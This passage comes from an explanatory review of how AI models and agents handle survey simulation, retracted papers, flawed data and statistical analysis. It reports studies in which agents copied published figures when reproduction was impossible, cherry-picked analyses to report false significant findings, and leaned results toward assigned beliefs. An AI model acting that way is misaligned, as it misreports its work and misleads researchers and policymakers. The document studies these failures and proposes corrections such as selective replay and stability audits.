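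Framing also changes people's answers to surveys, so some of the 16% could be realistic. Differences between paraphrases are harder to explain this way, and *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) describes systematic variation between prompts with the same meaning. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found only small differences between similar instructions, such as "You are a consistent survey respondent" with and without further guidance. In that test, the models received half of each real person's answers and had to predict the rest. Instructions may matter less when a model has real answers than when it has a short demographic description, though nobody has compared the two directly.

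Stable answers can still be poor substitutes for real ones. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), six models reproduced American survey answers better than they reproduced the individual respondents, which matters for any analysis that relates one answer to another. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) fitted regressions to simulated respondents to predict a performance score from attitudes and engagement, then tested those regressions on real people. On average, the predictions were worse than giving everyone the mean score (an R² of −0.14). A few very bad models lowered that average, but the median of −0.06 was also below zero.

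### When simulated answers can be used

American statistical agencies already use models to label survey text. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau now sends about 500,000 fewer descriptions of jobs and industries to human coders each year. Lynda Laughlin, who heads the branch responsible for this work, told a meeting of federal statisticians that agencies still need to know where the errors concentrate, how they affect published statistics and when a person has to review the result.

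Participants at the same meeting discussed simulated answers as a possibility that still needs testing. The main advice came from Kristina Gligorić, an academic and one of Thomas's co-authors, who suggested that models might help to pretest questions, simulate respondents or decide whom to ask what. She warned, however, that models may produce the answers researchers want to hear. Simulated answers need to improve inference, reduce bias and hold up against known benchmarks, not just sound plausible.

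The evidence needed to validate simulated survey respondents depends on their purpose. They can help find confusing questions even if their opinions resemble nobody's, but using them to estimate public opinion requires a comparison with real answers. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) proposes matching validation to the intended use. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests first using the variation in human answers to identify the questions on which simulation is likely to work.

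For estimates, slides on the National Academies website recommend the same correction as for labels, using an example with 100 human answers and 10,000 simulated ones. How much this helps depends on how well the model predicts individual people's answers. On a yes/no question that divides the public evenly, 100 people alone give a margin of error of about ±10 points. If the model gets the overall split right but predicts each person's answer no better than a coin toss, the simple correction widens the margin to about ±14 points, because it adds the model's errors to the natural variation between people. Design-based supervised learning would largely avoid that loss by giving the simulated answers almost no weight, but they would then add almost nothing to the 100 real ones.

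## Do AI systems notice unsound data and studies?

An analysis can be wrong because it relies on a retracted article, a faulty dataset or code with a mistake in it. An AI system can miss such a problem because it lacks the knowledge, for example when a journal retracts an article after the model's training ended. It can also fail to check something it has in front of it, such as a retraction notice on the page or a negative taxi fare in a table. An up-to-date list of retractions helps with missing knowledge, but only if the system checks it. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models missed many problems of both kinds, though they often did much better when the prompt pointed to the problem.

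### Retracted articles

Journals retract articles when serious errors or misconduct come to light after publication. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether three open-weight models without web access could identify retracted articles from their titles and abstracts. The test used 161 widely discussed articles, all retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

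All three models recognised the same 14 articles as retracted, where independent guessing would have produced about one such match at most. They wrongly called other articles retracted in only about 0.1% of usable answers, so their correct answers were not lucky guesses. But the models were prompted to answer "from its title and abstract", and they often answered "no" because the text didn't mention a retraction. They may therefore have had information about more retractions than they reported.

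The models did far better when the text contained a notice. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison group turned out to have titles beginning with "RETRACTED:", and the models identified them in eight of nine answers when given the full text. It helped that these models were asked a direct question. The blogger aarontay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, gave OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page and asked for a summary. Neither model warned that the paper was retracted. Google's NotebookLM also tended to ignore the stamp unless the user asked about it. This informal test used only one paper, but it suggests that a model can have the notice and still not mention it.

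An earlier test by Thelwall and colleagues can't separate the two causes. In 2025 they had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 articles 30 times each. Of these articles, 173 were retracted and the rest had other known problems. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or concern, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. ChatGPT rated 190 of the articles at or near the top of the scale, according to the magazine Horizons. When the researchers asked about specific claims from retracted articles, ChatGPT at least partly endorsed almost two thirds and called 1% false, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. Some of those claims may be true, since a retraction doesn't make everything in an article false.

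Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and five of the most recent. For each article, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the article, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

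| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct | Articles included in topic overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools made specifically for research came last. However, requiring five correct answers is strict, and the researchers also marked vague answers such as "heavily criticized" as wrong.

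A tool can also avoid recommending a retracted article just by failing to find it. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, three models answered one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was also best at identifying the article behind the question, so DeepSeek's result doesn't show that it recognised retractions.

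Models may also rely on an author's reputation when guessing whether a paper has been retracted. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references, including 50 retracted and 50 intact papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers, Retraction Watch reports. They wrongly called almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other authors named J. Boldt. Extra suspicion of Boldt's work is reasonable, but calling an intact paper retracted is a factual error.

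Giving an AI tool retraction data can greatly reduce how often it cites retracted papers. An MIT Technology Review report, copied in the AI Incident Database, describes a test with 21 retracted papers in which Consensus cited 18 without a warning. After the company added retraction data from several sources, the tool cited five.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for this kind of test: 1 minus the ratio of retracted papers cited without a warning to citations that support a claim. Because retractions are rare, a system that cites broadly could score about 0.998 without checking for retractions. The score is therefore informative only for subjects with many retractions.

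ChatGPT was still recommending retracted papers in October 2026, when McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked it for trustworthy research on two topics. It recommended a paper retracted in 2017 for a question about how soy labels affect taste, and a paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data for a question in immunology. It mentioned neither retraction. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens.

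### Weak studies that remain in print

Most weak studies are never retracted, so a model has to find their faults by reading them. Thelwall also gave the three models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether the research methods contained any "clear errors", not counting doubtful cases. Gemma answered "yes" for 97% to 100% of the articles in each journal, GPT-OSS for 58% to 95% and DeepSeek for 58% to 86%. Thelwall checked the claims about 30 articles and found only two plausible serious problems. The other claims were wrong or concerned trivial slips, such as a missing decimal point.

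A "yes" from Gemma is almost no evidence that an article has a serious error. Even if Gemma answered "yes" for every article with a serious error, it would also answer "yes" for about 97% or more of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio would be at most about 1.03, which would raise a 10% probability of a serious error to only 10.3%. Several models were also too strict with reliable news sites, but to a much smaller degree.

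Medical researchers need more specific judgements. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, reviewers rate each clinical trial's risk of bias on separate points, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many dropped out. Reviewers have a strong incentive to automate some of this work, because a review takes an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*. But Thelwall's test included no human risk-of-bias ratings, so it doesn't show how well models would match human reviewers. A useful comparison would have to report agreement on each point, including the points on which a trial is sound.

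### Flaws in datasets

An experimenter can test whether a model notices a flaw by planting one that changes the answer. Suppose a table lists three taxi fares, $18.50, $25.00 and $28.75, and the model has to calculate the average. The experimenter changes the last fare to −$1.00. A model that averages all three numbers gets $14.17, while one that drops the impossible fare gets $21.75.

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind, built from 53 questions about real datasets. For each question, experts wrote code that plants up to five types of flaw in no more than 10% of the rows. The code also produces a repaired table and calculates the correct answer from it. The models answered the same questions about the clean tables, as a check on whether they could do the calculation at all. The table shows the accuracy of four models that could write and run code.

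| Model | Clean table | Missing values | Invalid entries | Implausible extremes | Mixed formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 51% | 55% | 83% | 79% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74% | 55% | 65% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 38% | 42% | 60% | 74% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 21% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 14% |

o4-mini answered every question about the clean tables correctly, so its errors on the flawed tables can't come from an inability to do the basic calculation. Contradictions, such as a ride that ends before it starts, were the hardest flaw for three of the four models, probably because finding them requires comparing several columns.

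The drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure of how often models notice flaws. A model could notice a missing value but fill it in differently from the experts, and its answer would count as wrong. Conversely, Gu and colleagues found that models with code sometimes applied a generic routine, such as dropping all incomplete rows, without identifying the problem. The prompt told the models to watch for all five types of flaw, so they would probably do worse with an ordinary request. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

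Tests from 2026 show that AI agents still easily miss flaws that come without an error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five AI agents faulty responses from their tools. The best agent, based on DeepSeek, handled 29 of 40 cases with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, and 76 of 80 cases with other faults. The weakest, based on Llama, handled 13 of 40 and 64 of 80. When asked for India's current population, three of the five agents gave a figure from the 2011 census, although the year was in the data.

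*Fail Loudly* (2026) counted silent errors, which are plausible but wrong results delivered without a warning. An agent that repeatedly checked its own work still made silent errors in 405 of 1,054 data-analysis tasks (38%). Software that checked individual operations as they ran reduced the number to 289 (27%). These totals include all kinds of analytical mistake, so they don't show how many came from unsound data.

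Agents sometimes miss a flaw that is obvious to people. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), agents reviewed a manuscript with fabricated results that all ended in the same decimal digits. Only Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 noticed, and most of the others criticised minor problems instead.

But agents can find errors that people have missed. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents working separately on data about Quran recitations both reported the same training example as probably mislabelled, and human reviewers confirmed the error. Nobody had asked the agents to look for errors, but they were trying to write a program that fitted every example, and a wrong label made that harder. A reviewer can finish a review without noticing a fabricated decimal, which may be why most agents passed over it.

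Background knowledge can help AI systems find errors when that is their task. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, planted wrong brand names in a set of 500 Amazon listings. A language model found them with an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for a simple rule, because it could draw on background knowledge of which brands make which products. On another task, matching listings of the same product, the rule did just as well as the model.

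### Accurate data that answer the wrong question

Data can be accurate and still unsuitable for a particular use. Suppose a child-welfare agency wants to predict which children will come to harm if it does nothing. Its records cover 100 similar children. Of the 80 who received help, 8 came to harm, and of the 20 who did not, 10 came to harm. A model trained on all 100 will predict an 18% risk, but the risk without help is 50%. Training only on the children who received no help gives the right figure, provided that the recorded characteristics capture all the relevant differences between the two groups.

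*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models would notice this problem when they wrote code for such predictions. Without a hint, none of the six models tested in August solved it in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models tested in September, including GPT-6 Astra, solved it in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the prompt explained the intervention and how people would use the predictions, the newer models almost always solved it, so they had the necessary statistical knowledge but often didn't apply it unprompted.

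When given no hint, the newer models mentioned the problem without fixing it in 57% of their child-welfare responses. This is another case of models not acting on what they recognise. Some of these responses stated that the predictions reflected past decisions. A careful reader would then know not to treat the predictions as what the risk would be without help, but anyone who ran the code without reading the explanation would still get the wrong number.

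### Errors in code and missing materials

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, ran a randomised experiment on whether AI helps researchers check published work. At seven events between February and November 2024, they assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, find errors in its code or data, and propose further checks. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they wished. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, code or data themselves. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at first and later also on GPT-4o.

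| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only (33) | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted (35) | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led (35) | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Major errors are those that could affect a paper's conclusions, such as a wrongly defined variable. The human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as the AI-assisted teams, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in minor errors were not statistically significant. AI-led teams did not report significantly more nonexistent errors than the other teams, so their main weakness was missing real ones.

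It is unclear why teams with access to ChatGPT found fewer major errors. The researchers may have relied on it too much, but the AI-assisted teams that used it less found fewer errors than those that used it more. That comparison was small and not randomised. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also far weaker than current models, so the result for AI-led teams is now mostly of historical interest.

Newer agents are much better at running other people's code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Given the original data and code, Claude Code got 93% of the tasks right and Codex got 62%.

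Ten of the tasks were impossible because necessary materials were missing, and the correct response was to report this. The table shows how often the agents did so over three runs of each task.

| Materials and instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Available data and code | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same, with the paper and an instruction to find results close to it | 70% | 60% |

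Both agents always noticed the missing materials when they had no paper to consult. When they had the paper, they sometimes copied its published figure instead of reporting that they couldn't reproduce it. They could recognise the gap, so this was a failure to check rather than a lack of knowledge. A copied figure is especially misleading because it looks like independent confirmation of the paper.

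Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the instruction to match the paper made both agents worse. For Claude Code, however, they compare its 70% rate of correct answers under that instruction with its runs without the paper. Compared with runs that had the paper but not the instruction, its correct answers rose slightly, from 19 out of 30 to 21, so there is no sign that the instruction did further harm. Codex's correct answers fell from 27 to 18. Ten tasks are too few to measure either effect precisely.

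The problem did not show up in the agents' average accuracy, because so few of the tasks were impossible. Adding the paper raised Claude Code's score over all 221 tasks from 93.4% to 94.5% and Codex's from 62.1% to 65.4%.

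## What reduces these weaknesses, and how can analysts allow for the rest?

Developers can build systems that weigh sources by a fixed rule or reconsider a question under another framing, and analysts can measure how much the remaining weaknesses affect a result. Simple changes to prompts also helped in earlier experiments. Models made slightly better use of sources after rating them, were less sycophantic when the user's statement was turned into a question, and analysed data more consistently when the task named the statistical target. But much of the problem remained after these changes. Human labels can correct estimates based on a model's labels, but they can't show which of several defensible analyses to believe.

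### Weighting sources outside the model

Models can often tell which of two sources is more reliable but still ignore the difference when they answer. A developer can get around this by having ordinary software weight the sources. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, Reliability-Aware RAG. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.

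The system first estimates how reliable each source is, without human fact-checkers:

1. It generates test questions from the documents, such as "What causes COVID-19?"
2. The language model answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents. A filter replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know".
3. Software groups answers that mean the same thing and treats the answer with the most votes as correct. At first, all sources have equal votes.
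4. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know". The software converts this share into a weight and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

When a user asks a question, the system works down the list from the most reliable source, stops once a set number of sources have provided an answer, and takes a weighted vote among them.

With N sources, a source of reliability w gets a weight of Nw − 1. With nine sources, a 90% reliable source gets 7.1 and a 60% reliable source gets 4.4, so two of the weaker sources outvote the stronger one. That is reasonable when a question has many possible wrong answers, because two sources will seldom make the same mistake by chance. On a yes/no question, it gives the weaker sources much too much weight, since by Bayes' rule it takes six independent 60% sources to outweigh one 90% source. The method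 allows a smaller N, and setting it to 2 for yes/no questions would come close to the right weighting.

The researchers tested the system on three collections of general-knowledge questions, using artificial sources whose reliability they controlled. In one version, every source was right either 10% or 90% of the time. With models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, the system consistently gave more accurate answers than ordinary retrieval or a vote that counted every source equally. These models are old, but the voting happens outside the model, so the approach should carry over to newer ones.

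The method fails when sources make the same mistakes, because it infers reliability from agreement. Suppose three websites copy a text that is wrong on four of ten test questions, while two independent sites are right on all ten. The copies win the four disputed questions by three votes to two. The software then rates the copies as 100% reliable and the independent sites as 60%, so it gives each copy a weight of 4 and each independent site a weight of 2. In the next round, the copies win by 12 to 4.

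Copying is common on the web, as Metales and colleagues found with news articles. A developer could merge near-identical pages before the vote, though rewritten copies would be harder to catch, or start from expert ratings instead of equal weights. A developer could also train the model to discount copies, but the two small models that Huang and colleagues trained this way still gave copies some weight. Voting also can't help when only one source answers the question, which is when the models in the SMeL Test most often repeated dubious claims.

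### Reconsidering the question under another framing

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tried to make models less sensitive to framing in questions about social stereotypes. Their main test used BBQ, a benchmark of short scenarios about people from different groups. In the scenarios they chose, nothing indicates which person a question refers to, so the right answer is always "unknown".

Eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters relied on stereotypes about twice as much, on average, when the question was negative as when it was neutral or positive. For example, on a bias scale where 0 means no lean towards the stereotype, Qwen2.5 3B scored 10.6 on questions about disability with positive wording and 45.8 with negative wording.

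DeFrame has the model answer the question, rephrase it with the opposite framing, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise its first answer. On the BBQ bias benchmark, this reduced the gap between the framings by an average of 92% and the overall bias by 93%. Other prompting methods lowered the overall bias but often left the gap in place, so lower overall bias doesn't guarantee more consistent answers across framings.

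These reductions may overstate the benefit. A model that answered "unknown" to every question would have no bias and no gap on this test, but would be useless when the scenario did identify the person. The method also requires several model calls per answer, and its effect on factual questions or advice may be quite different.

A simpler approach is to ask the question in several ways and average the answers. If phrasing typically shifts a measured rate by 5 percentage points in a random direction, averaging over five phrasings reduces the typical error to 2.2 points, and over 20 phrasings to 1.1. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the phrasings share, such as the exaggerated gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans.

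Averaging over opposite framings can also hide how much a model's answers depend on wording. In Chandramouli and Gernand's test, GPT-4.1 made the safe choice 100% of the time with the gain wording and 38% with the loss wording. The average is 69%, but there is no reason to think this is the model's "real" preference. An analyst should report the results for each wording.

### Opposite conclusions that pass review

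Anyone who receives an analysis from an AI agent would normally check the method. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether this is enough. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, four questions on which researchers disagree:

- Does immigration change how much the public supports welfare programmes?
- Is coffee good or bad for people's health?
- Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?
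- Does the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influence body mass index?

For each question, 20 agents were assigned one belief and 20 the opposite. All received the same real data and were told to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

On all four questions, the reports leaned towards the assigned belief. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes.

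The two groups' results were almost the same in the first round. They diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when each agent chose its final model. In one case, two agents got nearly identical negative estimates from a simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took its estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed its estimate to differences between countries and added controls for them.

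The agents also differed in how they measured immigration. Counting immigrants already living in a country tended to produce negative results, while counting new arrivals tended to produce positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration belief counted new arrivals more often. Both measures are defensible, so a reviewer has no reason to reject an analysis for using either.

A separate AI system, Codex with GPT-5.4, checked the 160 reported analyses for major errors and passed 137 of them (86%). Three people with PhD-level statistical training rated each of 40 analyses without knowing that AI had produced them, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposed beliefs. So even when a report looks sound, another that looks equally sound might reach the opposite conclusion.

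The pass rates don't show that the analyses were free of major errors. The reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, not the code, and another agent had already repaired some of the statistical tests. The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). Since both passed most of them, they would have agreed on more than 60% by chance, so they did little better than chance at finding the same errors.

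These results seem to conflict with those of Alizadeh and colleagues, who found that an assigned belief had no detectable effect on agents analysing the same immigration question. The age of the models probably explains much of the difference. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration experiment. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents assigned the anti-immigration belief found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 assigned the opposite belief found a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

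### The m-value

Even if newer agents ignore assigned beliefs, one dataset can still support many conclusions, so a reader needs to know how unusual the reported one is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how extreme a reported result is among the results of other acceptable analyses of the same data.

Suppose a study reports that a training programme raises wages by 8%. Agents then produce 1,000 other acceptable analyses of the data, and 30 of them find a rise of 8% or more. If the researchers had committed to testing for a rise, the m-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. By default, however, the method doubles the share in the smaller tail, to match the usual two-sided test, so the m-value is 0.06. For a reported result t, the formula is

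m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result of t or less, share with a result of t or more).

A p-value is the probability that the same analysis of new data would give a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. The m-value instead keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. A result can have a tiny p-value even if few other analyses would produce it.

For the immigration question, the researchers collected the statistical models that agents with positive, negative and neutral instructions had tried. After review, 4,392 analyses remained, at a total cost of about $100, and 71% of them found a negative effect. The range containing the middle 95% of the estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis mattered more here than sampling error.

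They then compared this collection with 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been random draws from the collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting, which is plausible. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and using different models can also produce unusual results. The 897 analyses also aren't independent, since each team contributed about 21 on average.

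The hardest question is who decides which analyses belong in the comparison. In this method, the person who writes the agents' instructions largely decides what they try, and the reviewer decides which analyses stay. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with an extreme anti-immigration belief could make an extreme negative result look ordinary. In the wage example, suppose someone adds 500 analyses by enthusiasts for the programme, and 100 of those analyses find a rise of at least 8%. The share in the tail goes from 3% to 8.7%, and the m-value from 0.06 to 0.17, even though the data and the reported analysis are the same.

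An m-value measures how typical a result is, but the typical analysis may be wrong. In Yang's experiment on throat cancer, Claude Opus 4.8 adjusted for the wrong variables in two thirds of the runs on a harmful vaccine. Unless the reviewer caught the mistake, a collection of such runs would make the correct estimate look less typical than the wrong one. A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask why the analyst made unusual choices, which may be justified.

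### Correcting for an agent's choice of analysis

The newer models that ignored assigned beliefs still selected favourable results when a user wanted something to report. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%. A test chosen in advance would have produced a significant effect in about 5%.

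They correct for this by running the agent again on parts of the data, a method they call selective replay:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value. The researcher saves its code.
2. Software draws many random subsamples and runs the saved code on each. It sorts them into favourable subsamples, where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one, and unfavourable ones.
3. A fresh copy of the agent receives each subsample with the original prompt and carries out its own analysis.
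4. The researcher counts how often the new agents choose the original analysis in each group. A match requires the same statistical model and the same hypothesis, but not the same code.

If an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result, the p-value it reports needs a correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the reported p-value is 0.02 and there is no real effect. Of 1,000 new datasets, 20 would have a p-value of 0.02 or less. If the agent selects the analysis for 30% of those 20 and 10% of the other 980, it reports the analysis on 6 + 98 = 104 datasets. Six of those 104 have a p-value of 0.02 or less, so the corrected p-value is 6/104, or 0.058. If the agent selected the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would need no correction.

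In general, if u is the reported p-value, a₁ is the rate of selection on favourable subsamples and a₀ the rate on unfavourable ones, the corrected value is

u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

The table shows how often GPT-6 Luna's results were significant before and after correction. To be cautious, the researchers counted a corrected result as significant only if the upper limit of its confidence range was below 0.05.

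| Data | Agent's own p-value | Corrected | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated programme with no effect (99 datasets) | 98% | 5.1% | about 5% |
| Data from three real studies with a placebo treatment (102) | 97% | 5.9% | about 5% |
| Simulated programme that raises employment by 6.2 points (99) | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated programme that raises employment by 9.6 points (99) | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

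The correction removed nearly all the false findings. The first two rows each contain only five or six errors, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. The correction also missed half of the smaller real effects. In 19 of the 99 datasets in the first row, no new agent chose the original analysis again. When that happens, the method has nothing to estimate from and treats the result as not significant.

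That row used 640 new agent runs per result. At $1.68 each, the cost of an analysis in Miao and colleagues' experiment, those runs would cost about $1,075. That is cheap for a result that will influence a policy, but few people would spend it on a routine query.

Gunsilius and colleagues also applied the method to David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They asked GPT-6 Luna for the most statistically compelling finding. It reported that the increase in New Jersey's minimum wage had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. New agents chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value was 0.043, with an upper limit of 0.052, so some evidence remains, but it is weaker than the agent reported.

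Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selection on the same task and declined to lead with the smallest p-value. It recognised the original study in 18.7% of its runs, but hiding the data's origin made little difference. The same model reported a false finding in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task doesn't justify skipping the check on another.

### Why agents' own corrections are not enough

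Agents often noticed that they had run many tests, and they corrected for this themselves. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 analyses and applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Selective replay gave a p-value of 0.053.

The standard correction requires a list of tests fixed before anyone looks at the data. The agent's list depended on what it happened to run, and the number of tests ranged from 6 to 194 across different subsamples. The corrected figures were also easy to miss. In the simulated trials, only 7% to 25% of the four agents' reports with a significant main finding gave the corrected p-value in the opening.

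### What selective replay assumes

The method doesn't require a theory of how the agent works, but it does depend on several other conditions:

- The user wrote the prompt before seeing any results and didn't revise it. If someone runs the agent five times and keeps the best report, the replays don't reproduce that choice.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people, schools or countries. The method as it stands doesn't cover time series or maps.
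- The p-value would be accurate, at least in large samples, if someone had chosen the analysis in advance.
- The agent favours good results on the subsamples at least as strongly as it does on the full data.
- The agent chooses the same analysis often enough for the researcher to estimate the rates. A vague prompt makes this less likely.
- The agent's code does what the agent reports, and the agent can judge correctly whether two analyses match.

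The proof also assumes that each subsample is a small fraction of the data. The simulations used a tenth, but the minimum-wage application used 150 of 410 restaurants, and an application to the immigration data used 16 of 46 countries. The proof therefore offers less assurance in these two applications.

Selective replay also can't correct a bad analysis. If an agent adjusts for the wrong variable every time, regardless of the results, the method detects no selection and leaves the p-value unchanged.

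The correction and the m-value can differ, as they did in the immigration data. GPT-6 Luna, writing for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank, tried six measures of support for welfare and reported the one with the clearest effect, which was negative. It was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result was favourable as it was overall, so the correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The m-value was 0.23, because many other agents' analyses found similar effects. The result was typical of what agents find in these data, but an analyst who calculated only the m-value would have missed that the agent picked it for its strength.

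### A stability audit

Most analysts can use a less demanding check. *Probing the Stochastic Machine* (Zheng, 2026) describes a stability audit, an exercise for graduate students in statistics. The students give an AI tool a whole task, from loading the data to writing the report, and repeat it several times. They then change the prompt or split the data, and trace how the differences affect the conclusion. For beginners, Zheng suggests asking a chatbot for the same short joke in two fresh conversations and comparing the answers.

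The experiments in the earlier sections suggest which changes an audit of a real analysis should include.

| What the analyst changes | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (about 20 fresh runs) | Ordinary variation between runs |
| The wording, without a change of meaning | Sensitivity to wording |
| "Show that X raises Y" to "Determine whether X raises Y" | Influence of the expected answer |
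| The name of the exposure, to "Exposure X" | Influence of the model's prior |
| The data, to a random half | Dependence on particular cases |
| The model, to one from another company | Dependence on the model |

The unchanged runs are the baseline for every other comparison. With 20 runs, analysts can detect only large effects. Even if all 20 agree, the true rate of the opposite conclusion could be as high as 14%. Analysts need about 60 runs per version to reliably tell a 10% rate from a 30% rate.

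For every run, the analyst should record the outcome measure, the excluded cases, the control variables and the rule for drawing a conclusion. Comparing only the estimates isn't enough, because Claude Code's conclusions changed when it was told to find support.

An audit of an AI system that answers from documents also needs a test in which the answer should change. The analyst can swap the names of a reliable and an unreliable source while leaving their claims as they are. If the answer never changes, the system is ignoring where its information comes from, even if it also gives the same answer when the question is paraphrased.

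Zheng points out that variation in a model's answers can show where the model is uncertain, so an analyst who uses a model to label texts could have a human read the ones whose labels change. But a stable answer can still be wrong. Zheng gives the example of lawyers who use language models to find the ordinary meaning of a legal term. A model might give the same answer every time, but that answer might only reflect how often words appear together in its training text, which isn't what a court needs to know.

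### Fixing the prompts in advance

An audit has little value if the analyst runs it and then reports only the most convenient version. Preregistration, which means publicly committing to hypotheses and methods before collecting data, is the usual safeguard in psychology and medicine. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, adapts it to studies in which AI agents are the subjects, and much of the template also suits studies that use agents as analysts or labellers. The researcher registers:

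- the exact model version, its settings and the date of access;
- every prompt word for word, including system instructions and examples;
- how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it;
- what happens to refusals and malformed answers;
- the model and prompt that will score the answers, if a model does the scoring.

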